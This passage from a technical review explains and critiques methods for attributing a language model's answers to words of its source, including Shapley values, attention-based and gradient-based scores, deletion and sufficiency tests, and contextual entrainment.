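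$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

Suppose the two web pages that both say the shop is closed on Mondays give "Mondays" a probability of 0.9, whether the model sees one or both, and that the probability is 0.1 with neither. Whichever page is added first raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each page's Shapley value, averaged over the two orders, is 0.4. Both pages have a leave-one-out score of zero, because removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9. The drawback of Shapley values is that the number of subsets doubles with every added piece, reaching about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98 sentences. L-SHAP reduces this number by varying only the pieces near the one it is scoring.

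*TokenShapley* reduces the computation by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For each token in the source, the software stores the token with a numerical representation of the words before it. To attribute "1987", it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar to the text before "1987" in the answer. A set of source tokens gets $v(S) = 1$ if the closest match in the set is followed by the token that the model wrote. An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for this predictor in time that grows with the square of the source's length, or in proportion to the length when the predictor uses a single match, as it did in all the experiments.

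With this shortcut, the score reflects resemblance more than influence, because TokenShapley never measures a change in the language model's own probabilities. Only source tokens identical to the answer token can get a positive score. If "1987" occurs twice in the leaflet, TokenShapley can pick the occurrence in the more similar context, but it could not have traced "smaller" to "few", as MIRAGE did.

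The designers had numbers, years and names in mind, since a sentence may contain several such facts from different places. They tested whether the method found the passage that annotators had linked to marked key words. On the QuoteSum dataset it did so 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the language model, against 76% to 84% for a method that matches hidden states. On the smaller Verifiability-Granular dataset it scored 82% to 85%, against 62% to 71%. But the hidden-state method's inventors had reported higher scores for two of the same models, about 90% on QuoteSum and 78% on Verifiability-Granular. Against those scores, the gains are roughly 2 and 7 percentage points. The results also combine all kinds of key word, so they don't show whether numbers, names or dates benefited most.

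### Matching hidden states

The rival method compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it processes a text. It scores a source token $z_t$ by the cosine similarity between its hidden state and that of the answer token $y_i$:

$$\cos\big(h(y_i), h(z_t)\big) = \frac{h(y_i) \cdot h(z_t)}{\|h(y_i)\|\,\|h(z_t)\|}$$

One run of the model supplies all the hidden states. The method assumes that an answer token and its source have similar states, which is most plausible when the model copies. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as good at finding verbatim passages and weak on paraphrase. It can also miss the source of copied text. In the *TokenShapley* tests, a model had to look up a value in a list of random keys and values, a task that a plain text search solves perfectly. Matching hidden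 states found the right entry in 91% of cases for Llama-3 and 73% for Mistral.

### Attention, and why it piles up on the first token

Attention weights look more promising because they record how a model gathers information from earlier tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. At each position, a head gives every available token $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$ and adds up the tokens' value vectors $v_t$ in those proportions:

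$$o = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q_t}}{\sum_u e^{q_u}}$$

where $q_t$ is the head's raw score for token $t$. The simplest attention map averages the weights over all heads and layers.

Attention weights do not reflect the content of the value vectors, however, so a heavily weighted token may contribute very little. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* points out that the model also computes the weights before it emits the next token, so they are the same for every candidate. An attention map for "1987" would be the same as the map for "1978" at that point.

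Much of the weight also goes to tokens with almost no meaning, which researchers call attention sinks. Each head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token has information the head can use. The usual explanation is that training leads such a head to place its spare weight where it does no harm. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it, and punctuation marks are common and carry little content. The value vectors of these tokens tend to be small, so the head adds little to the computation.

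Suppose that, averaged over heads, the first token gets a weight of 0.70, the punctuation 0.10, "1987" 0.12 and everything else 0.08. If the software gives the highest weight the darkest shade, "1987" is only about a sixth as dark as the first token, and a reader sees one black token at the start of a nearly white page. Hiding the first token helps, but a full stop with a weight of 0.06 is still half as dark as the year. If the software adds up the weights within each sentence, a sentence with many commas gets a higher total just because of the commas.

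Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors removes part of this distortion. Gradient methods can also show it. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) traced a model's forecasts of a random series of numbers and found raised scores for the earliest numbers, which they attributed to attention sinks.

### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights from some heads are a much better guide to the influential words than weights from others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a model a football report and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The answer mentioned kicks of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently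 arbitrary token.

Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a source piece is

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_k)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s_k)$ is the attention that the head gives to the tokens of $s_k$, averaged over the chosen part of the answer. To learn the coefficients, AT2 uses random deletions like those of ContextCite on 2,000 training examples, with 32 deletions for each. It adjusts the coefficients until the scores of the pieces left in the input predict, as closely as possible, how the probability of the answer rises and falls.

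AT2 is trained once, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, while ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for each answer. AT2 therefore takes less total computation than ContextCite after about 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the target task. The same approach can also trace an answer to a model's reasoning tokens. The coefficients are public for several models, and *Tokengeist* (2026) reuses them to trace conversations with many turns.

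AT2 is trained to maximize correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. Its scores therefore rank the pieces of a source, but a score of 2 has no fixed meaning in terms of probability, and shades aren't comparable between two answers.

In *MultAttnAttrib*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) use only 8 of the 1,536 attention heads in a model that reads text and images. They chose these heads using 90 questions whose evidence was already labelled. For each question, they ran the model on the original document, then again with the evidence replaced by unrelated material of the same size. If a head's attention to that place fell, the head was responding to the content and not merely to the position. About 80% of all heads scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps explain why averaging attention across all heads works badly.

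The method attributes an answer by averaging the attention of the eight heads and picking the highest-scoring window of 144 tokens, the highest-scoring images or both. This took 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds for asking the same model to name its sources. For evidence in images, its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for MAVIS, a method that prompts the model for citations. For evidence in text, it scored 0.60, below MAVIS at 0.76 and TracLLM at 0.71. Tran and colleagues selected heads that were good at finding labelled evidence, whereas AT2 learned from the effects of deletions. The windows their method highlights are therefore better candidates for text that supports the answer than for text that influenced it.

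### Gradients

A gradient estimates influence without deleting anything. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding $x_t$, and the gradient gives the rate at which an output $f$ would change if those numbers changed slightly. Here $f$ is usually the log probability or the logit of the chosen answer token. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all input tokens at once. Two common scores are

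$$\left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} \right\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_t \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}$$

One way to score a source token is by the size of the output's gradient with respect to the token's embedding. Another, input times gradient, estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes at a constant rate as it shrinks.

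Language models often break that assumption. When a token already has a probability of 0.999, its log probability is almost flat, and raising its logit by one unit would, at the current slope, add only 0.001. The gradients can therefore be tiny even if deleting one sentence would change the answer completely. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input:

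$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\, da$$

The scores then add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. The method needs a backward pass for every step along the path, and Liu and colleagues used 20 steps in their comparison. The result also depends on the baseline, and no text is an obvious choice for a blank input.

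Jacobian Scopes, their own method, returns to a single backward pass but lets the user choose what to explain. The model turns its final hidden state $y$ into probabilities for the next token. If $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ describes how that state responds to input token $t$, the score is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \| v^{\mathsf T} J_t \|$$

where the vector $v$ selects the relevant kind of change. For the Semantic Scope, $v$ belongs to a particular word, and the score is simply the size of the gradient of that word's logit. It traced one model's prediction of "liberal" to "Columbia" and of "conservative" to "the South".

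The Fisher Scope covers the whole distribution of possible next words. Liu and colleagues use the curvature of the KL divergence from the unchanged output, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is zero too. They can calculate the curvature from the model's output probabilities. They take $v$ to be the direction in which a small change in $y$ alters the distribution most. When a model translated Dante, the Fisher Scope linked "world" to its literal counterpart, "mondo". For a line with many possible phrasings, it spread the influence over several Italian words. A third version, the Temperature Scope, traces how confident the model is.

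In deletion tests, the best of the three significantly beat integrated gradients and input times gradient in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though some margins were small. All three still treat the network as linear around the actual input, so they can miss an effect that appears only when a word is removed entirely.

HETA combines curvature with attention and ablation. Its score for the influence of token $i$ on the next token is

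$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ follows attention through the layers, weighted by the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ measures how sharply the slope of the log probability changes around the token. It is meant to catch tokens whose gradient is zero but whose removal still affects the output. $I_i$ is the KL divergence that results from masking the token. Because $M_i$ multiplies the other terms, a token that attention appears to bypass scores near zero even if masking it would have a large effect.

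For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full table of second derivatives would have about 4.4 trillion entries. That is too many to compute, so HETA estimates the values it needs from random probes. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it is still slower and uses more memory than simpler methods. They report that it beat nine other methods in every comparison, but one of the main results is hard to interpret. The score subtracts the share of attribution on irrelevant text from the share on relevant text, with the relevant words labelled by two GPT models rather than people. The score therefore can't exceed 1, yet the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10.

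### Passing credit backwards

Relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used to divide credit between source and prefix, also gives a score for each source token. If $c_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, the credit passed back to unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} c_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

This rule keeps the total credit constant from layer to layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. It suits a plain sum, but attention multiplies its weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input, so the credit for the product has to be divided between them. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the values. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) instead designed propagation rules specifically for attention layers.

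Like input times gradient, AttnLRP multiplies the input by a gradient, but it modifies the gradient calculation at attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this as $R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$, where $z$ is the output and the tilde marks the modified gradient. The calculation therefore takes about as much compute as one backward pass. Like the shares in the translation study, these credits don't predict the effect of deleting a word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this mismatch.

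Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces the path from the source words to the prediction. It treats the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are token representations and whose edges are the operations that connect them. The software works backwards from the prediction, keeps only the most important nodes and edges, and needs a single forward pass. The resulting graph can show the intermediate positions through which "1987" passed from the leaflet to the answer, which coloured text cannot show.

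### What access each method needs

Someone using a commercial model through an online interface can apply only a few of these methods. Leave-one-out and ContextCite don't need the model's internals, but the interface must report the probability of a text that the user supplies. Probabilities for newly generated text aren't enough, because the model may write a different answer after a deletion. MExGen doesn't need the probability of a supplied text when it compares texts. The amounts of computation below are for each new answer and exclude any preparation.

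| Method | Cost for each new answer | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per piece, plus one | Probability of a given text |
| ContextCite | 32 runs or more | Probability of a given text |
| MExGen | Runs in proportion to the number of pieces | Text alone, or probabilities |
| TokenShapley | A search through stored source tokens | Numerical representations of the text |
| Hidden-state matching | One run | Hidden states |
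| Averaged attention, AT2, MultAttnAttrib | One run or less | Attention weights or hidden states |
| Simple gradients, Jacobian Scopes | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | One backward pass per step, often 20 or more | Gradients |
| HETA | One masked run per token, plus curvature estimates | Attention, value vectors and gradients |
| AttnLRP | One forward and one modified backward pass | The network's code and weights |
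| Information flow routes | One run | Internal computations |

When the original model is closed, a user can feed its answer to an open model and compute the attribution there. The map then shows which words of the source would have led the open model to that answer, but the closed model may have relied on others.

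## Do the highlighted words really drive the answer?

If the dark words on a map drive the answer, deleting them should make the answer less probable, and deleting the pale ones should have little effect. To test this with a deletion curve, the software removes source words from highest score to lowest and records the probability of the original answer token after each step.

Suppose the museum's leaflet has only five words, "Gallery opened 1987, former mill". As before, the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.92 with the leaflet and 0.04 without it. Map A ranks the words "1987", "opened", "gallery", "mill", "former". Map B ranks them "gallery", "mill", "opened", "1987", "former". The probabilities below are invented.

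| Words deleted | Probability of "1987", Map A's order | Probability of "1987", Map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. The area is 0.15 for Map A and 0.62 for Map B. Map A's smaller area is better because the probability fell sooner. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the test for image classifiers in 2018, along with an attribution method called RISE, and some researchers now call the test RISE too. The reverse test, insertion, starts with an empty source and adds words back in the same order, so a good map makes the curve rise early.

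The deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. A map that gives "1987" 93% of the total score and a map that gives it 30% produce the same curve if they rank the words alike. Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) also compares the size of each word's score with the effect of deleting that word. Deleting "1987" first causes 0.82 of the total fall of 0.88, or 93%, so the first map would score better on MAS.

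Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran deletion tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They removed 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's classification flipped. Each method's score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better. When Llama classified film reviews, deleting tokens in random order scored 0.177. Integrated gradients scored 0.169 and plain gradients 0.168, both slightly worse than random, although both beat random on insertion tests. Value Zeroing scored best, at 0.262. It blanks one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect, which is itself a kind of ablation, so it has an advantage in a test based on ablation.

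### Keeping only the top words

A sufficiency test keeps the highest-scored words, removes the rest and checks whether the model can still give the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran this test in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, using long documents and multiple-choice questions. When they removed the lowest-scored half of the tokens, Qwen3-14B answered 77% to 82% of the questions correctly, whichever attribution method had scored the tokens. The methods differed clearly only when more tokens were removed. At 95% removal, accuracy was 36.2% with AT2, which learns which attention heads to rely on, and 10.1% when tokens were scored by gradient size.

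The paper's own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), reached 51.2%. ABO searches for small adjustments to the attention each token receives that make the chosen answer token as probable as possible, then uses those adjustments as scores. A high score therefore shows that more attention to a token would favour the answer, but the token may not have caused the answer in the original run.

### Recovering planted evidence

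Unlike those two tests, a recovery test requires knowing beforehand which words matter, so the researcher plants the evidence and checks how much of the attribution score falls on it. Zhang and colleagues hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated essays and asked the model for the password. Because the names were made up, the model couldn't answer from what it had learned in training. Unlike recovery tests on reasoning tasks, this one required only copying. The hit ratio was the share of the total score that fell on the planted sentence, the question and the opening instructions, all of which the researchers counted as correct.

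The hit ratios were low. With Mistral 7B, AT2 was the best of six existing methods at both 1,000 tokens of input (20.4%) and 10,000 (5.6%). ABO scored higher but also fell, from 45.3% to 15.4%. Much of the misplaced score went to words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence breaks. With Llama 2 and 4,000 tokens, multiplying the input by its gradient did slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

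Part of the fall in the hit ratio, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse, comes from the larger number of irrelevant tokens in the longer text. Equal scores for every token gave hit ratios of 7.2% at 1,000 tokens and 0.72% at 10,000, so the relevant text was about 72 tokens at both lengths. These figures imply that the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. The hit ratio fell even as this contrast grew, because thousands of small scores add up. On a coloured page, the planted sentence might well stand out more in the longer text.

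The hit ratio can also rise because scores are concentrated on fewer tokens. Suppose all 72 relevant tokens had the same score and every other token had a score 8.2 times lower. Squaring every score would raise the hit ratio from 5.6% to about 33%, more than twice ABO's result, without changing any token's rank. ABO's search includes a penalty that pushes most adjustments down, which may explain part of its lead here. The penalty can't explain ABO's lead in the sufficiency test, where only the ranking counted.

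### Text the model never trained on

Deleting even one word can break the grammar around it, and several deletions leave only fragments like "Gallery former mill". Models may handle such fragments erratically, which lowers the curve for any map. Comparing with random deletion is therefore useful, but it doesn't remove the problem because different maps leave different kinds of fragments.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. A score must predict how the output changes when someone changes the input (agreement), and the model must have trained on inputs changed in that way (validity). Changes that use zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks usually fail the validity condition, so the measured effect partly reflects how the model extrapolates.

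One way around this is to replace a word with plausible alternatives instead of leaving a hole. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token $z'$ that could stand in the place of token $z$:

$$\text{score}(z) = \log \frac{p(Y \mid z, \text{rest})}{\sum_{z'} p(Y \mid z', \text{rest})\; p(z' \mid \text{rest})}$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and "rest" is the remaining input. Suppose the model gives 1987 a 2% chance of being the opening year based on the surrounding words alone. If the leaflet named another year, the probability of answering "1987" would be about 0.01. The average is then 0.02 × 0.92 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.028, and the score is 3.5. Each altered leaflet reads naturally, but the full sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary, and the weights must be calculated using a model that predicts each token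 only from the tokens before it.

Another response is to blank tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. Huang and Chan examined such a pair of metrics, called Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for the effect of removing important words. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. The result is

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_S)}{\Delta_0}$$

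where $\Delta_S$ is the change in the model's output distribution after this random blanking, and $\Delta_0$ is the change after blanking everything. A value of 1 means that the surviving tokens preserved the original distribution.

### Controlling how much text survives

These metrics are flawed because a map with higher scores keeps more text. With 900 words, an average score of 0.1 keeps about 90 words and an average of 0.5 keeps 450. The larger selection will usually preserve the output better, even if its scores are meaningless.

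Huang and Chan fix the average before comparing methods. They raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map, so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the share to be kept. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.36, with the order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95%, with 15 random blankings each time, and took the area under the resulting curve.

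The table shows sufficiency results for Llama on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. The two score columns have different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Method | Average words kept without the control | Sufficiency without the control | Sufficiency with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
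| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Without the control, random scores ranked second, only because they kept the most words. With the control, they fell to last, attention rose from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second. Any earlier ranking based on the uncontrolled metrics is therefore suspect.

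However, the control did not produce a clear winner, because the gap between the best method and random scores is only 0.05. When Huang and Chan removed important words instead of keeping them, random scores beat five of the eight attribution methods on the same reviews. Random scores came first for Mistral on single-sentence reviews. Blanking may explain some of this, because it replaces tokens with zero vectors, which are still unfamiliar input for the model.

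Grad-ELLM had the best average on removal across five datasets, at 0.919 for Llama. But that average depends heavily on one set of yes/no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also chose the number of model layers Grad-ELLM used by what scored best on each dataset, an advantage the other methods did not get.

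### How far the methods disagree

Attribution methods can highlight the same text quite differently. In one example from Huang and Chan, the model correctly judged a review containing the phrase "very little positive" to be negative. Grad-ELLM put the whole phrase among its top 10% of tokens. Other methods tended to select "positive" alone or words near it, which would leave a reader wondering why a positive word had led to a negative verdict.

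The rankings of methods also change with the task, the size of the model and how the test is run. In the deletion tests on Llama, attention was one of the two best methods for film reviews, at 0.257. On passages with yes/no questions it scored 0.239, barely above random deletion at 0.229, while DeepLIFT scored 0.296. Attention had the sixth-best average for controlled sufficiency on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the best on the 70-billion-parameter version. When Huang and Chan froze the smaller model's attention pattern, so that blanking a token could not redirect attention elsewhere, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh on removal.

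Some disagreement between methods is legitimate, because a gradient, a leave-one-out score and a share of credit measure different things. But when methods disagree, a reader who sees only one map can't tell how much of its pattern comes from the choice of method. The disagreement also doesn't show which method is wrong. The choice of model matters too. According to Madsen and colleagues, earlier research found that two models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory attributions for the same input, which makes it riskier to explain a closed model's answer with an open model's map.

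### Older disputes over the same question

The first big argument was about attention maps. As Shilpika and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example instead of training a model to produce them. The exchange showed that attention needs testing before anyone relies on it, but not that it is useless. The results above, where attention ranges from first place to near random, are consistent with this.

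A year earlier, Adebayo and colleagues had proposed a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers and computed the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced much the same map for the randomized network and seemed to be tracing edges in the image. Yona and Greenfeld later argued that the choice of images had influenced some of these results, since a map may look stable when the object is the only thing in the picture worth highlighting. A map can also pass the check and still be wrong, because the check only tests whether the map depends on the trained weights.

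In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues studied methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a baseline. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Roughly, integrated gradients report an average slope between the baseline and the real input, and many different slopes at the real input are compatible with the same average. The theorem concerns what can happen across a class of models, so it doesn't show that a particular language model's map is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding on the exact question and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it.

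### VISTA: a map without the model

A map can look sensible even if its scores don't come from the model. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes an Infosys tool that colours the words of a prompt. The tool doesn't need the model to score the words, but the paper presents it as showing how they contribute to a model's predictions without access to the model's internals.

VISTA looks up each word in GloVe, a fixed table that gives every word a list of 50 numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. It adds up the lists for all the words in the prompt, subtracts one word's list and measures how much the total changes in direction, in length and across the 50 numbers. The word's score is the product of these three measurements. No language model reads the prompt or writes an answer at any point. An optional extra step fits a statistical model to the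 scores and the words' positions, but that model is trained to predict VISTA's own ranking.

The same prompt therefore gets the same map whether the model is large or small, and whether it answers correctly, refuses or writes nonsense. Randomising the model's weights would not change the map. The basic score also does not depend on word order, so each word gets the same colour in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Ahmed and colleagues list some of these limitations, including that GloVe does not account for context and that the method does not model interactions between words.

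The scores still look plausible, but they cannot have come from the published formula. In the published example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores 10.60, "processes" 6.94 and "The" 0.0018, and most people would rank the words in a similar way. However, five of the seven words have a direction score above 0.5, so removing any one of them would turn the total by more than 90 degrees. Each of the five would then have to extend further in the direction of the total than the total itself does. The other two words also extend in that direction, so the seven could not add up to the total.

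VISTA might do better than random in a deletion test simply because nouns and verbs usually matter more than articles in language generally. A fairer test holds the prompt fixed and varies the model or the answer, since the map should change when the words' influence changes.

### BLIP: a subset that reproduces the answer

An attribution method can include the test itself instead of scoring words first and testing the scores afterwards. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, which searches for a small set of source sentences that leads the same model to the same answer. BLIP needs only the model's text output, so it works with closed models. One intended use is checking names that a model has extracted from police records dozens of pages long.

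BLIP first splits the source into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. In its simplest form, it gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model produces the original answer again. It then tries deleting sentences from those blocks, one at a time or in growing batches, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer intact. It repeats this until removing any single sentence would change the answer. A language model judges whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

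On five collections of 500 questions each, BLIP's final subsets averaged between 3% and 11% of the source. Finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. They always reproduced the answer because BLIP only returns subsets it has checked. By comparison, when Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the sentences behind an answer, its lists were enough to reproduce the answer in about 74% of cases. On two further collections, built from tables with known correct rows, BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions.

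A subset of the input can be sufficient to reproduce an answer without supporting it. A model asked for a paper's publication year may give the same year when given only a reference to another paper from that year. If the task is to average 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is a valid minimal subset. If the model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the minimal subset for that answer can be empty.

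A sufficient subset is also not necessarily what the model used when it read the whole source. If two web pages both say that the shop is closed on Mondays, BLIP keeps one and discards the other, although the model may have relied on either. This is still more useful than two leave-one-out scores of zero, and Lin and colleagues offer an extension that looks for several subsets. They also found that adding randomly chosen sentences back to a minimal subset changed the answer in roughly one case in ten. They compared BLIP with text search and with models' own lists of sentences, but not with ContextCite or similar methods, which they suggest could rank the blocks in BLIP's first step.

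### Steerling-8B: training the model for the test

Guide Labs has tried to remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs by changing how the model is trained. Its diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. The proportion masked varies from almost none to almost all, so the model trains on texts with every amount of missing information. Madsen and colleagues, who developed the model, argue that it learns to treat the mask as meaning "no information at this position". Replacing a word with the mask then shows the effect of the word's absence, whereas an ordinary next-token model has no equivalent token.

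Madsen and colleagues define the ideal score of an input token as how much the output's logit falls when the mask replaces that token. But to colour the prompt, they use integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. They say the model was trained on the states along the path from the mask to the real token, which seems too strong. In training, each position holds either a whole token or a mask, while the points along the path are numerical blends of the two. Masking one word at a time would avoid the blends but require a separate run for each word.

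The developer's claims go further than the evidence published with them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February announcement of the model, describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. The company promises quantitative evaluations in later posts. Its main figure so far is that over 84% of the contribution to each token passes through a part of the network built around concepts. That figure describes the model's internal structure and doesn't test whether the highlighted words of a prompt drove the output. Comparing a deletion curve made with the mask token against random deletion would test this directly.

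Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Even if the mask works as intended, it is part of Steerling-8B, so it can't make ablation fairer on the conventional models that generate most of the answers people want to check.

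## Does a highlighted token mean that the document supports the claim?

Even if an attribution map passes every deletion test, so that the highlighted words did drive the answer, those words may not support what the answer claims. Suppose a leaflet says "The museum closed for repairs in 1987, six years after it opened", and a model answers "The museum opened in 1987". Deleting "1987" from the leaflet would make this answer far less probable, so a faithful map has to highlight that token. But according to the leaflet, the museum opened in 1981. The map correctly locates the cause of the error, and a reader who takes the highlight as confirmation will repeat it.

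### Words that gain probability by appearing

A model can also make a word more probable just because it appeared in the input. Niu, Yuan and colleagues call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). They gave five models (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters) simple factual questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with and without a short text before each one. The text was a true statement about something similar, a true statement about something unrelated, or a single random word. The table gives one example of each, with average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B over 15 kinds of fact.

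| Text in front of the question | Word from that text | Its probability without the text | Its probability with the text | Correct answer without the text | Correct answer with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On the inside, bananas are white." | "white" | 0.48% | 3% | 39% | 47% |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | "Ottawa" | 0.008% | 0.25% | 38% | 35% |
| "Promotion" | "Promotion" | 0.034% | 0.35% | 38% | 34% |

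The word "Promotion" can't support any answer about mangoes, yet random words like it became ten times more probable. That is a log ratio of about 2.3, which would look dark on an output-side map. But most of these increases would never appear on a map, because a map colours only the words that the model wrote, and such a word still has only about one chance in 280 of coming next.

Entrainment matters more when the repeated word is a believable answer. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant to the second. Adding such a sentence reduced Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the right answer over the repeated one by an average of 3.86 logits, which divides the ratio of their probabilities by about 47. That average covers only the 76% of test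 cases in which the model initially favoured the right answer and the added sentence had a clear effect, so the typical effect is smaller.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured whole sentences and let the models answer freely. They compared the probability of "Paris is part of France." as an answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?" with and without that sentence in front of the question. Across six models, the added sentence raised the natural-log probability by an average of 2.02 per token, making each token about 7.5 times more probable. A true but irrelevant statement of this kind cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use, fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%, and that of the corresponding version of Mistral-7B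 didn't fall at all.

Copying the wrong answer may not account for all of the lost accuracy. The base version of Gemma-2-9B dropped to 7.6% after a true statement about something else, but only to 29.3% after a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France." If copying were the main cause, the false statement should have lowered accuracy more, as it did for Llama, which dropped to 22.4%. When the statement is false, however, the document does support the wrong answer "France", so the error comes from the document.

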